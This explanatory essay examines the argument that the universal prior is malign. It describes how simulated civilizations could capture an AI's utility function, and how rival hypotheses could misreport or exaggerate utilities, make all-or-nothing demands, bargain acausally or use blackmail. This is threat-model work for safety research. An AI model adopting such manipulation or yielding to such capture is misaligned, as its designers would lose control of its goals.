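To find important decisions, a civilization has to know what people elsewhere do with the prior. But the prior is uncomputable, so a civilization inside a program can't compute it. nostalgebraist argued that this creates a dilemma. If the people who use the exact prior live in universes where uncomputable things are possible, no program can simulate them. If they live in computable universes, they must be using an approximation, and influence over the exact prior needn't carry over to it. In practice people would probably want an approximation that favours fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe before it prints anything is very slow. The civilization would then have no influence over the approximations it could understand, only over the exact prior, which it couldn't reason about well enough to find the important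 decisions.

The approximation could also lead to a loop. If its users run short programs, they may run the one that contains the civilization. A civilization that simulates these users then also simulates itself, but much more slowly, because it also has to simulate everything around the users' computer. By the time the inner copy reaches the moment when its output matters, the civilization itself will have passed that moment long ago.

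Others replied that the civilization doesn't need an exact simulation. One of ten experts advising a government, for example, can guess how the officials will decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist answered that some approximations leave out exactly what matters. A theory that ignores the very thin layer of air next to an aircraft's wing badly mispredicts how the air acts on the wing. The defender who gave the experts example thought that rough approximations often work even when players reason about each other. A chess program can't model its opponent's reasoning about its own reasoning indefinitely, but it plays quite well if it treats the moves beyond a certain depth as random.

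A reflective oracle, a mathematical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it, avoids the outright contradictions. It answers at random when any definite answer would make itself false. But if a civilization always did the opposite of what the oracle predicted, the prediction would be random, and so useless for planning. In other situations, an oracle could still rule out many actions. For example, if only two of 2^100 possible actions are consistent with its prediction, the prediction settles 99 of the 100 bits needed to specify the action.

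The choice of a utility function avoids part of this difficulty. The designers make the brain recording before the AI consults the prior, so if our universe is computable, a civilization can get the data by simulating ordinary history. The AI's goal refers to the exact prior, which ignores running time, so slow programs aren't penalized in principle. A 2018 clarification of Christiano's argument expressed doubt that anyone would use the exact prior, but made an exception for an AI that reasons about it abstractly and is too naive to worry about such influence. It is still unclear whether an AI with limited computing power could learn enough about these programs for their output to affect its actions. One commenter on nostalgebraist's objection preferred to say that the scenario is confused rather than that the argument is wrong, because so much depends on how someone gets access to an uncomputable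 prior.

### Changing the output

A civilization that has matched all the data can use its weight to promote any output it likes. Some outputs would take a very large number of bits to specify without a civilization's influence. They get much more weight if the inhabitants of a simple universe choose them, because the program then has to specify only the universe, the channel and whatever is needed to identify that choice.

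Christiano suspected some civilizations would keep making accurate predictions, but most would eventually distort them. The critic thought hardly any would dare to. If the inhabitants believe they exist only because somebody is running their program to make predictions, they will expect the first wrong bit to end the simulation and their lives. Most would rather keep predicting accurately than take that risk for an effect they will never see.

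Christiano considered this fear misplaced. The argument is about the exact prior, and nobody runs all of its programs. A program that prints a wrong bit loses its weight, but this doesn't affect its inhabitants.

### Counting the bits

Among the programs that reproduce the recording, only length affects relative weight. The intended hypothesis needs bits to specify the physics of our universe, including its starting conditions, and a rule that locates the person and reads off the recording. A rival needs bits for its own physics, its output channel, the decision to take part and the choice of target. If its civilization divides its effort equally among a million recordings, each gets a millionth, which is equivalent to adding about 20 bits to the program's length. The numbers below are invented.

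| Cost in bits | Intended hypothesis | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and starting conditions | 100 | 100 |
| Locating the person and reading the recording | 150 | – |
| Output channel | – | 60 |
| Decision to take part | – | 10 |
| Choice of target | – | 50 |
| Total | 250 | 220 |

The rival is 30 bits shorter, so it has 2^30 (about a billion) times the weight of the intended hypothesis. Its 50 bits for the target correspond to about a quadrillion equally important recordings. If there were a trillion times as many, specifying the target would take another 40 bits, and the rival's total would rise to 260. The intended hypothesis would then have 2^10 (about a thousand) times the rival's weight, leaving the rival with about 0.1% of the total.

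Nobody can estimate the figures in the table to within 40 bits. Christiano's one-in-a-billion share suggests about 30 bits for everything except the target, rather than the table's 170. The rival would then lead by 170 bits. Xu's upper estimate for a universe and its output channel is 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, which would put the rival thousands of bits behind.

The number of bits needed to specify the target is especially uncertain, because Christiano and his critic estimated it differently. Christiano took the logarithm of the number of predictions that the civilization wants to influence, which he expected to be rather small. The critic reasoned that the civilization has to select our universe and one person in it to write out this recording rather than another. It therefore needs the same 250 bits as the intended hypothesis, minus any bits that the anthropic update removes. The 250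 bits cancel, so the civilization's hypothesis wins only if the update removes more bits than it takes to specify the civilization's physics, its output channel and its decision to take part.

The two methods should agree if one knows all the quantities, but they lead to very different guesses. If specifying the target takes 50 bits, the anthropic update must save 200 bits, while Xu's figures add up to a saving of only 30 to 40. With a saving of 40, the target takes 210 bits and the rival in the table is 130 bits behind. If one also uses Christiano's 30 bits for everything else instead of 170, the rival is 10 bits ahead.

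Xu compares the rival's 10 to 1,000 bytes with the data, which would include at least a megabyte of information about what somebody is deciding and which version of the prior they use. This seems to leave almost a million bytes for further details about the rival. A commenter objected that the rival competes with the true explanation of the data, which may be far shorter than the data themselves. Xu replied that the megabyte referred to the shortest description. If even that is a megabyte long, then locating the right data requires a very long description, which a civilization could shorten a great deal. In the table, by contrast, the whole intended hypothesis takes about 31 bytes.

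### A predictor with no place in the universe

Xu's figure of 30 to 40 bits covers only the version of the prior and the importance of the decision. It leaves out the bits a civilization saves by ignoring places where nobody is predicting anything. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains that this saving persuaded Cole Wyeth to take the argument more seriously in 2025.

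Solomonoff's theory doesn't assume that the predictor is part of the universe, although we know that anyone who makes predictions about our universe has a brain or a computer inside it. Under the prior, the data might just as well come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust, so a hypothesis needs extra bits to specify a sensor connected to something that thinks. A civilization interested only in decision-makers ignores the stars and dust clouds anyway, so part of its advantage comes from a fact that any human reasoner would take for granted. This counts against Wyeth's earlier view that the prior weighs the evidence properly, and that if it gives a high probability to living in a simulation, one should take that hypothesis seriously rather than see it as an attack.

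A commenter on Xu's post similarly argued that every hypothesis needs a rule connecting its physics to the predictor's observations, and that a civilization can arrange for this rule to be unusually short. Christiano agreed that a theory without such rules would remove one of the rivals' advantages, but he expected them to still benefit from aiming at influential decisions.

The saving has a limit. If intelligent life spreads throughout the rival's universe, a program that describes that universe needs few extra bits to define intelligence. An innocent program could use the same definition to find the predictor in ours. Finding the predictor therefore can't take many more bits than describing the rival's universe, and Wyeth concluded that the rival doesn't drastically beat the alternatives. But the difference could still be 30 or 40 bits, which is enough to reverse the result in the table.

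A civilization generally can't gain weight just by running more simulations. Wei Dai, in a reply that Wyeth quotes, argues otherwise, imagining a civilization with our laws of physics that runs a trillion simulations of our world. Describing the real world or any one simulation takes the same laws, plus its own starting conditions and a pointer to it. If the starting conditions and pointers take about the same number of bits, Wei Dai argues, each simulation has about as much weight as the real world, and together they overwhelm it. But pointing to one simulation among a trillion generally takes about 40 bits more than pointing to the only one, which cancels the gain from having so many. In the discussion below the post, Wyeth also denied that running a trillion simulations multiplies a civilization's weight by a trillion.

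Wyeth lists several other conditions. The rival's universe must produce intelligent life without a built-in description of intelligence, because a program with such a description could use it to find the predictor directly. Its inhabitants must care very much about influencing other mathematically possible universes, and they need enough computing power to simulate them. Our universe must be computable and preferably simple, and the predictor in it must be able to reason about theirs. Any machine we could build would have to approximate the prior, and the argument may not apply to an approximation. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

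Wyeth also expected a rival to lose weight as the predictor makes more observations. The rival's program has to specify when the civilization intervenes, and this adds little to the program's length only if the moment has a short description. The number of short descriptions is limited, so such moments eventually become rare, and each one that passes without an intervention is evidence against the rival. But this could take many years, and an AI that needs a utility function before it can act can't wait that long.

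## How rival hypotheses would compete for the utility function

If one simulated civilization can match the brain recording, others probably can too, and each would want the AI to adopt its own goals. Writing as a member of one of these civilizations, Christiano suggested in 2021 that "we may mostly be competing with other consequentialists who are doing similar things." This assumed that the civilizations had a large advantage over innocent explanations of the data. He thought it reasonably likely that they would bargain early in their history to avoid wasting resources, and then use only enough to ensure that consequentialists together hold most of the weight.

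His remark is about people who use the prior to make predictions, so one has to infer how the same competition would go for a utility function from his comments on prediction, the two selection rules and some invented examples.

### A civilization that plans for competitors

The remark ends a story that Christiano wrote to make his argument more concrete, though he didn't consider the story particularly realistic. In it, a civilization spreads through its universe, lasts for a very long time and discovers that a Turing machine with 22 states could produce its physics. It has simulated a vast number of other civilizations, and perhaps one in a million of them defines simplicity using something like a Turing machine. Because the civilization's own thinkers see nothing profound in Turing machines, they take the discovery as a clue, though not proof, that they live inside the imagination of somebody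 thinking about a universal prior.

The civilization still cares about its own world and uses only a tiny fraction of its resources to influence the prior. Given the civilization's size, that could mean a billion billion years of effort. Its researchers run historical simulations to learn who uses versions of the prior that favour their universe, what decisions those users face and how they connect the prior to their sensors.

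These civilizations then choose output channels, considering which ones they can easily influence and which ones other civilizations will try to influence. To decide what data to write, they in effect sample civilizations at random and look at the data each one feeds into its prior. They favour cases where the prior gives their own universe a lot of weight and where they would gain most from changing the output. They never find out whether this works, so they keep writing to many channels indefinitely.

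Civilizations in different universes compete by trying to influence the same decision, where more weight for one means a smaller share for the others. They can't physically interfere with each other at a channel, as two civilizations in the same universe could, because each writes only in its own universe.

Each of these civilizations has to predict what the others will do and choose its own plan without ever seeing theirs. It gets no feedback to adjust to, unlike a shop that can lower its prices after losing customers to a competitor.

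### What a civilization can change

A civilization can't shorten the description of its own physics. The decision-maker's choice of machine determines how many bits it takes to specify the laws and starting conditions of the civilization's universe. Suppose it takes 100 bits for one civilization, Red, and 120 for another, Green. If they are otherwise alike, Green has about a millionth of Red's weight.

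Green can gain weight by writing its message in more places, so that more of the simple output rules find it. This has diminishing returns, because the simplest channels have most of the weight and Red will use its own simplest channels too. Green can also aim at fewer decisions. Each program prints only one sequence, so a program that prints the data behind one decision can't influence another. If Green aims at a million times fewer decisions than Red, it makes up its 20-bit disadvantage on those decisions but has no influence on any others.

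Accuracy also matters, because a single wrong bit eliminates a program. A civilization that can reconstruct all but 10 bits of the recording could write out all 1,024 possible versions on different channels. One of them would match the recording, but the civilization would have only about a thousandth of the weight that a perfect reconstruction could have given it. A civilization with more computing power might recover the missing bits.

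In forecasting, a civilization loses weight with each deception, but it can predict accurately until a potentially catastrophic decision comes up. Christiano thought that waiting would probably be less of a burden for the civilization than gathering more data would be for the people making the decision. When the prior is used to choose a utility function, every competitor should match the recording to the end, and none has a reason to reveal itself earlier.

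Once the recording ends, a civilization can report any utility function, even one that isn't its own, without its hypothesis losing weight. According to *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, these civilizations want access to resources in other universes, and one decision they might try to influence is which program to write and run next. Choosing a powerful AI's goal is the same kind of decision. A civilization would report whichever function it expected to bring it the most resources, and which function that is depends on how the AI combines the reports.

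### Optimizing, randomizing and choosing targets

The critic who doubted that a civilization could guess its output channel also doubted that careful planning would help. However intelligent an agent is, its chance of correctly guessing an unknowable value is limited, on average, by how random the value is. In the critic's example of 3^80 equally likely output rules, the penalty for having to guess is at least 127 bits.

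The critic also found it strange that a civilization would act on a guess. A sensible agent offered either a certain reward of 0.9 or a 50% chance of a reward of 1 takes the certain reward, rather than tossing a coin to decide whether to believe that the gamble will pay off. Acting on a guess can make sense if the agent then learns whether the guess was right, but these civilizations never do.

Christiano accepted the mathematical limit but not the conclusion. A civilization that wants influence could always choose at random, so its best plan must do at least as well. He expected the best plan to do many orders of magnitude better, because one effort can suit many output rules at once and most rules never read out anything interesting. The critic argued conversely that if even the best plan is bound to fail, then so is choosing at random.

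The critic later conceded that the inhabitants know they can make the output more likely to contain a particular 1,000-bit string by writing that string somewhere in their universe, because the output is probably simple relative to the universe. But the critic still thought this gave them only very imprecise control over the output.

This dispute affects whether any civilization beats the intended hypothesis more than it affects which civilization wins. If Red and Green each lose 127 bits by guessing, the loss cancels when we compare their weights with each other.

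Competition weakens the case for randomizing to save resources. A civilization that far outweighs everyone else loses almost nothing by halving its chance of acting. If an equally strong competitor takes part, the same saving reduces its share from a half to a third. Under the single-hypothesis rule, losing that one bit could put it behind its competitor and leave it with no share.

The critic also considered what happens if civilizations aim at different decisions. A civilization that concentrates on 1% of decisions gains about 7 bits at each, but any particular decision-maker has only a 1% chance of being a target. If many civilizations choose different targets, about 1% of them will aim at that decision-maker. Each of those has 100 times the weight there that it would have had by aiming at every decision, so their total weight is the same as if all the civilizations had aimed at every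 decision.

If the civilizations want the same thing and the AI uses the mixture rule, only their total weight matters. Under the single-hypothesis rule, dividing up the targets can change the winner. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 equal civilizations, each using just one program, and the intended hypothesis is a single program with a weight of 50. If every civilization aims at all decisions, each has a weight of 1 at a given decision. Together they hold 95% of the weight, but the intended hypothesis wins because it has the greatest individual weight. If each civilization instead picks 1% of the decisions, about ten of them aim at this one, each with a weight of 100. Their combined share is still 95%, but each of the ten now outweighs the intended hypothesis, so one of them wins.

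Concentrating weight on fewer decisions can also help a weak civilization against a strong one. Suppose Red has 400 units of weight, Green has 100, and there are 100 equally important decisions. If both spread their weight evenly, Red leads 4 to 1 everywhere. If Green instead puts everything into 20 decisions, it leads 5 to 4 in those. Red could prevent this if it knew which 20 Green would choose, so Green has a reason to make its choice hard to predict.

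Christiano thought that concentrating on a few predictions would rarely matter. In his view, civilizations could draw their targets from all important predictions, roughly in proportion to importance. If the channels they control have more weight than the simplest direct way of picking out an important prediction, they control every important prediction. If the channels have less weight, the civilizations might still control some important predictions by concentrating, but only a tiny fraction unless the two weights were almost equal.

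Civilizations with different interests might also partly avoid competing with each other, because each favours decisions that affect what it cares about. This is less likely to protect an AI's utility function. A powerful AI controls resources useful for almost any goal, so nearly every participating civilization would have some interest in it.

### Sharing resources under the mixture rule

Suppose three civilizations have all the weight that matters for an AI, with 0.5 for Red, 0.3 for Green and 0.2 for Blue. The AI uses the mixture rule and controls a fixed amount of resources that it can divide in any way. Each civilization cares only about the share x that goes to its own goal, and reports its utility honestly on a scale from 0 to 1.

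If utility is linear, meaning that every extra unit of resources is worth the same, the AI maximizes

0.5 x_R + 0.3 x_G + 0.2 x_B.

Moving 1% of the resources from Green to Red loses 0.003 and gains 0.005. The AI therefore keeps moving resources to Red until Red has everything, even though Green and Blue hold half the weight between them.

Now suppose that each civilization's utility is the square root of its share. A quarter of the resources then gives half the maximum utility, and each further unit is worth less than the one before. The AI maximizes

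0.5 √x_R + 0.3 √x_G + 0.2 √x_B.

It stops moving resources when one more unit would add the same amount to the average whichever civilization received it. For a civilization with weight w and share x, that amount is w divided by 2√x, so the best division makes the shares proportional to the squares of the weights. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which gives Red about 66% of the resources, Green 24% and Blue 11%.

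If Blue were the intended hypothesis, the designers would get nothing in the linear case and about a ninth of the resources in the other, even though the weights are the same in both. A hypothesis with a modest weight does well under the mixture rule only if the hypotheses with more weight have utility functions that level off, or if some plan happens to suit all the hypotheses.

The calculations also assume that the three goals are different. If Green and Blue had the same goal, their combined weight would be 0.5, equal to Red's.

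### Why rivals would misreport their utility functions

The AI gives resources to the civilization whose rating, multiplied by its weight, rises most in return. A civilization therefore wants its reported rating to respond strongly to the resources it gets, whatever its true preferences are. Without limits on the ratings, each would try to report larger numbers than the others. Large numbers can have very short descriptions, so a low weight would hardly be a handicap.

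An agent with unbounded utility may have trouble even if nobody is trying to deceive it. In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) studied an agent that is uncertain about its environment and whose hypotheses include every computable function. If its utility function is unbounded, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, so the agent has no basis for preferring one policy to another. The proof needs some assumptions, one of which de Blanc admitted may not be very plausible. This agent is uncertain about the world rather than its goal, but averaging unbounded utility functions over all programs invites the same problem.

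Christiano's 2012 definition limits utilities to between 0 and 1, which prevents unlimited exaggeration, but a civilization can still exaggerate within that range. Suppose the intended hypothesis has half the weight and rates two plans at 0.7 and 0.6. This gives the better plan an advantage of 0.05 in the weighted average. A civilization with only 6% of the weight can rate the same plans at 0 and 1, which gives the worse plan an advantage of 0.06, so the AI chooses the worse plan.

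The modelled person might have honest reasons for giving the two plans similar ratings, such as wanting to leave room at the top of the scale for much better outcomes. In a discussion of how an AI should treat the possibility that it is in a simulation, one participant used the same effect in the opposite direction, arguing that ordinary hypotheses could determine the AI's choices despite being less probable if much less utility was at stake under the simulation hypotheses. But the participant recognised that this argument isn't enough for an AI that doesn't yet know its utility function, because the simulators can interfere with whatever process it uses to find out.

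The designers could rescale every reported function so that its lowest rating is 0 and its highest is 1. This would stop a civilization from gaining influence merely by using more of the scale, but the civilization could still choose where on the scale its rating rises. The table shows how the AI would divide its resources among Red, Green and Blue if some of them did this. All the functions in the table already run from 0 to 1.

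| Reported utility functions | Red (0.5) | Green (0.3) | Blue (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All linear | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Red linear, Green fully satisfied by 59%, Blue by 39% | 2% | 59% | 39% |
| All square roots | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| Red and Blue square roots, Green all-or-nothing at 80% | 17% | 80% | 3% |

In the second row, Green and Blue pretend to be easily satisfied. Blue's reported rating rises steadily until Blue gets 39% of the resources, then stays constant. Up to that point, each 1% that Blue gets raises the average by 0.2 divided by 39, or about 0.0051. Each 1% that Red gets raises it by only 0.005, so the AI satisfies Blue first. The same calculation applies to Green, and Red gets what is left.

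In the last row, Green reports a function that assigns 0 to any share below 80% and 1 to any share of 80% or more. If the AI gives Green less than 80%, the best average it can get from Red and Blue is 0.539. If it gives Green 80% and divides the remaining 20% between Red and Blue, the average is 0.541. The AI therefore gives Green 80%, which is more than three times the share Green would have received by honestly reporting a square-root function.

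Such a demand is risky. If Green asked for 81%, the AI would refuse and Green would get nothing. Green would also get nothing if it asked for 80% but had half the weight it thought it had. No civilization sees the others' reports, and each may be unsure about the relative weights by much more than one bit. A cautious civilization would ask for less, or report a function that rises in several steps so that it still gets something if it has misjudged its position.

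The others can adjust as well. If Red foresaw the second row, it could claim to be fully satisfied by 50% of the resources, and the AI would then satisfy Red first. Green and Blue could then ask for less too. But if they all made modest demands, one of them could gain by making a steeper one. It isn't clear that this reasoning ever leads to a stable set of reports.

If the intended hypothesis reports honestly while the others don't, it will usually lose out. In the table, Blue drops from 11% to 3% only because Green exaggerates. The modelled person has unlimited time and computing power and might foresee this, but to counter it they would have to report something other than their considered judgment, and the point of consulting them was to get that judgment.

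### When only the leader counts

Under the single-hypothesis rule, no hypothesis gains by misreporting its utility function, because the leading hypothesis's report is adopted in full and the other reports have no effect. The hypotheses therefore compete only for weight.

Christiano and the critic disagreed about whether this rule makes things harder for consequentialists. The critic had proposed an AI design that relies on the single most probable model of the world, and Christiano suspected that agents inside the models would take it over. The critic put the chance of this at about one in five, high enough to concede the point in practice, but still thought Christiano's argument was much stronger for a mixture of models. They were discussing models of the world under a prior that penalizes slow programs, so their discussion only partly applies to utility functions.

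One of the critic's reasons was that civilizations can't combine their weights under the single-hypothesis rule. The critic was willing to bet that, in a mixture, a team of consequentialists with a tenth or even a fiftieth of the weight could take over our world. Under the single-hypothesis rule, the team's combined weight wouldn't help, because one member alone would need more weight than every other hypothesis.

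For a bounded utility function, a fiftieth of the weight looks too small for a takeover. Suppose the intended hypothesis has the other 98% and outputs the square root of its share of the resources. The team would get about 0.04% of the resources with an honest square-root function, and about 4% with the largest all-or-nothing demand that the AI would accept. With a tenth of the weight, the largest such demand would be about 21%, which is a serious loss for the designers but not a takeover. The team could get much more if the intended hypothesis used only a small part of the utility scale.

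The critic's other reason was that the methods civilizations use to gain weight probably have short descriptions. If so, an innocent program that used the same methods directly might be slightly shorter. Under the single-hypothesis rule, even that small advantage would leave the civilizations with no influence, while in a mixture they would still have some.

Christiano didn't see why the methods would have short descriptions. Aiming at important decisions and at users of a particular prior seemed to him no simpler than the simplest physics that produces life. The critic attributed the disagreement to different intuitions, asked whether they were at least within a few bits of each other, and was unwilling to rely on the intuition.

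Christiano also questioned whether choosing the most probable hypothesis differs much from drawing one at random according to its weight, since the winner may just happen to have a slightly shorter program.

If 900 programs containing civilizations and 100 innocent ones all have about the same length, one of the 900 will be the shortest about 90% of the time, as in a random draw. This comparison fails when one side has a few short programs and the other has many longer ones. A faithful model of the person could then win with 10% of the weight if the other 90% were spread thinly over thousands of civilizations, and a civilization could beat thousands of slightly different faithful models in the same way. The rule favours whichever side has its weight concentrated in one program, and nobody knows which side that would be.

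The critic had thought Christiano's earlier figures of one in a million or one in a billion meant that no single consequentialist hypothesis was likely to have the greatest weight. The critic only realized during this exchange that Christiano thought one plausibly would.

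## Bargaining and threats between the rivals

A civilization gains much less from exaggerated reports and extra output channels if its competitors give them up. The rivals could all gain by reporting one compromise utility function and keeping the resources they would have spent outdoing each other. In a comment on *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, Christiano expected civilizations to recognize this early. But no rival can propose terms to another or check whether the other has kept them.

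### Cooperation without contact

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* starts with a game devised by Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and can't communicate. Anyone who answers C adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and anyone who answers D adds $5 to their own. Each person gets $5 more by answering D, whatever the others do, but they each get $38 if all answer C and only $5 if all answer D. The letter says that the participants think alike about such problems. According to Oesterheld, someone who believes this should answer C, because choosing C makes it more likely that the others choose it too. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

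Under the single-hypothesis rule, the rivals face much the same choice. The winner does best if it reported its own goal, but if none of them knows who will win, they might all prefer a guaranteed share. Suppose, as an invented example, that Red has a 75% chance of winning and Green 25%, and that each rival's utility is the square root of its share of the AI's resources. If both report their own goals, Red's expected utility is 0.75 and Green's is 0.25. If both instead report a function that gives Red 83% of the resources and Green 17%, Red's utility is 0.91 and Green's is 0.41, whoever wins.

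Both gain because their utilities level off. If the utilities were linear, Red would value a 75% chance of everything the same as a guaranteed 75% share. Agreement would then help only by saving effort or by letting them choose a plan that suits both goals.

Under the mixture rule, honest reports already produce a kind of compromise. Oesterheld assumes that if every party likes one option at least as much as another, the compromise should rank it at least as high. Given this assumption, a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi implies that the compromise is a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions, which is what the mixture rule calculates. An agreement would mainly stop the rivals from exaggerating and from putting more and more resources into increasing their weights.

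Either side could also gain by breaking the agreement. Suppose Red and Green have equal weights and both report the average of their two square-root functions, so each gets half the resources. If Green secretly goes back to reporting only its own function, it gets 90%.

### Proofs instead of simulations

Red could try to predict Green by simulating it, but Green may be simulating Red, including Red's simulation of Green, and so on without end. Andrew Critch argues in *Acausal normalcy* that civilizations could avoid this by writing proofs about each other, and points to a short result called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement "both rivals report the compromise", and let □x mean that x is provable. The lemma states that if one can prove □(□x → x) → x, one can also prove x. The proof takes six lines:

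1. x implies (□x → x), because a true statement follows from anything.
2. Therefore □x implies □(□x → x).
3. By assumption, □(□x → x) implies x.
4. From lines 2 and 3, □x implies x.
5. Line 4 now has a proof, so □(□x → x) holds.
6. From lines 3 and 5, x holds.

Neither rival has to simulate the other. But line 3 assumes that both follow a decision rule of reporting the compromise once they can prove that a proof of their doing so would be enough. Red can adopt such a rule, but it still has to find out whether Green has one.

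Critch also thinks that dealing with one partner at a time is inefficient, and that civilizations should instead ask what norms would be acceptable to civilizations in general. This requires less knowledge about Green in particular. He suggests norms about respecting boundaries, such as requiring a civilization to get another's consent before invading its surroundings with copies of itself or other artifacts. Applied to the universal prior, a norm like this might prohibit capture altogether, not just wasteful competition over it.

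Critch doesn't expect such norms to enforce themselves, and strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and obey them. A commenter asked why civilizations would settle on norms instead of each working out its own utility function and merging it with everyone else's. The commenter also suspected that many participants might be AIs that other civilizations had created by accident, which would make it even harder to guess what they would agree to.

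### Finding the other parties

According to the reference article *Acausal Trade*, it can be enough for such a trade to know, with some probability, that the other party is a powerful optimizer with a certain utility function and a use for resources. The utility function is the hardest of these to know. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* objects that there are far more possible partners than atoms in the visible universe, too many for even a superintelligence to predict their specific decisions.

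Competition under a universal prior shortens the list of rivals, because a civilization whose program is 100 bits longer than Red's is not a serious competitor by itself. But the number of programs may almost double with each extra bit of length. Many weak rivals could then together have as much weight as a few strong ones, and a short list would omit most of them.

A rival that the others overlook gets nothing from the compromise, so it has no reason to stop competing. A rival also gains little if the others know it exists but not what it values. Oesterheld notes that a value system has less influence on the others' decisions if they are very uncertain about its content, even if they give it a high weight.

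The rivals would know the modelled person unusually well, since they have to reproduce the recording of that person's brain. If the intended hypothesis had some chance of winning, the rivals would have some reason to seek the person's agreement, and a settlement might leave some resources for human values. But the person is supposed to report a considered judgment, and if they would do that whatever the rivals did, the rivals would have no reason to offer anything.

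### How similar their reasoning must be

Civilizations that try to influence the prior all treat influence without contact as a reason to act, since otherwise they wouldn't be competing. So the rivals are probably more alike in how they make decisions than civilizations chosen at random, but they may still not be alike enough to bargain with each other.

In Hofstadter's game, a player who answers C gives up $5 to gain at most $38, so answering C is worthwhile if it raises the probability that each other player answers C by more than about 13 percentage points. With only two players it would never be worthwhile, because the most a player could gain is $2. Reporting the 83% compromise is worthwhile for Red only if it makes Green at least 29 percentage points more likely to do the same. Green needs an increase of 48 points, because when it wins, the compromise has it hand Red most of the resources.

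If Green's connection to Red is weaker than that, Green will report its own goal, and if Red foresees this, it has no reason to compromise. Oesterheld acknowledges that his arguments often assume perfect correlation between the parties.

Even perfectly similar rivals that agree to keep their joint spending as low as possible can have trouble settling which of them should spend anything. Oesterheld considers a similar puzzle in which five of 20 people each win a billion dollars if exactly five of the 20 reply to a letter. Because they all reason identically, the best they can do is each reply with a probability of one in four, which succeeds only about 20% of the time. The rivals have an advantage because their universes differ. They could all conclude that the civilization with the shortest program should do the spending, provided that they agree on which one that is.

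### Agreeing on the shares

Red and Green could plausibly divide the resources in several ways. The table compares each with the outcome if they reach no agreement, using the same invented numbers as before.

| Rule | Red's share | Change in Red's utility | Change in Green's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for both utility functions | 50% | −0.04 | +0.46 |
| Shares proportional to chances of winning | 75% | +0.12 | +0.25 |
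| Equal gains for both | 83% | +0.16 | +0.16 |
| Utility functions weighted by chances of winning | 90% | +0.20 | +0.07 |

The first rule scales both utility functions to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them. Oesterheld objects with the example of a beggar and a millionaire. If their compromise gives equal weight to both sets of preferences, the millionaire spends half her resources on the beggar's wishes and gets little in return. She would be better off without any agreement, as Red would be in the first row.

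Oesterheld prefers equal gains but calls this criterion underspecified. It leaves open what the gains are measured against, such as no compromise at all or the same compromise without that one party, and whether a party that contributes more should gain more. In some of his examples, no choice of weights reliably benefits everyone.

Under the single-hypothesis rule, the rivals don't need to agree exactly on a split. Suppose Red reports the 90% split and Green reports the 50% split, each choosing the rule in the table that suits it best. Their expected utilities are 0.89 and 0.41, and both still do much better than they would without a compromise. The serious risk is that one of them concludes that its fair share is everything.

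The shares also depend on how much the parties know when they choose. Oesterheld imagines two agents who will each receive a piece of cake of the same flavour. Each can keep the piece or give it up so that the other gets a piece 20% larger. The first agent likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the second has the opposite taste. The day before, when neither knows the flavour, they do best to agree that whoever likes it more will get all the cake. If both flavours are equally likely and a piece of the less preferred flavour is worth 1, each agent gets an average of 2.2 under this agreement, compared with 1.5 if they keep their own pieces. If the cake turns out to be vanilla, the first agent gets nothing and will want to withdraw.

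A civilization that has discovered how short its program is on a Turing machine is like an agent who has seen the cake. If it knows it will win, a guaranteed share no longer attracts it. Oesterheld recommends committing before learning such facts. Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, argues that an agent can't commit before it exists, and that once it exists, it gains nothing from a deal with agents who might have existed in its place but don't. He compares such a deal to insurance against non-existence.

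Armstrong makes an exception for agents who care about worlds where they don't exist and can get something in return from whoever lives there. He sees this as ordinary acausal trade. Red and Green seem to fall under the exception. Green's program has its weight in the prior whether or not anybody runs it, so Green's report could help Red. A civilization with negligible weight has nothing comparable to offer, so Red would lose nothing by leaving it out.

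### Committing first

Any split that gives Red between 56% and 94% benefits both civilizations. Green could declare that it will report only its own goal unless it gets at least 43%. If Red takes this demand as given, it does slightly better by agreeing than by refusing. But Red could equally insist on 93%, and then Green would do slightly better by agreeing. If both make their demands, they reach no deal.

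In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that consequentialists want to make commitments as soon as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. He uses "consequentialists" in a narrower sense, for agents who look only at expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to an exploitative demand whenever that is its best remaining option, even if another agent maliciously put it in that position.

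The rivals have no common clock to show which acts first, so the first mover is the one whose decision the other takes as fixed. Green gains an advantage if it settles on its demand without first predicting Red, because Red then has to adapt to Green. This gives both civilizations a reason to stop thinking too early, when they know least about what the other will accept.

Some critics doubt that very capable agents would fall into this trap. When two players divide $10, an intelligent player can refuse $1 from someone who has committed to keeping $9, because accepting would reward the commitment. A player known to reason this way is less likely to receive such an offer. Such a player isn't a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense, so the size of the problem depends on how many of the rivals are consequentialists. Another proposal is a waiting period during which everyone can see the others'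 commitments and withdraw their own. But civilizations in separate programs could only predict each other's commitments, and those predictions might restart the race.

### Blackmail

Green's demand for 43% leaves Red no worse off than if they had never considered a deal. Green could also threaten to report a utility function that favors whatever Red most wants to prevent. Green would lose its own chance at the resources if it carried out this threat, so making the threat only makes sense if Green expects Red to give in, and Green has little reason to threaten a rival that reliably ignores threats.

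The 2013 forum post against indirect normativity claims that combining Christiano's 2012 proposal with acausal blackmail creates a serious problem, and reports that Christiano agreed it was serious. The post omits the argument because the forum prohibited discussion of such blackmail at the time. It doesn't identify who would threaten whom or indicate whether simulated civilizations play any part.

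One participant in the discussion replied that the problem isn't specific to indirect normativity. A distant attacker can use blackmail to take control of any AI that considers how others reason about its choices, unless its designers have prepared for this. Even an AI that considers only physical consequences is vulnerable if it meets agents who can make credible commitments. The participant added that nobody yet knew how to describe an arrangement in which blackmail never benefits the blackmailer. Christiano's proposal therefore looks no worse than its competitors, and switching to one of them wouldn't help.

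Another participant doubted that one can distinguish blackmail from ordinary bargaining. Calling something blackmail might mostly express a feeling that the bargain is very unfair. The two cases involving Green seem different because the first only withholds a benefit, while the second makes Red worse off. But the difference depends on what would have happened otherwise, and two civilizations that have never met may not agree on that.

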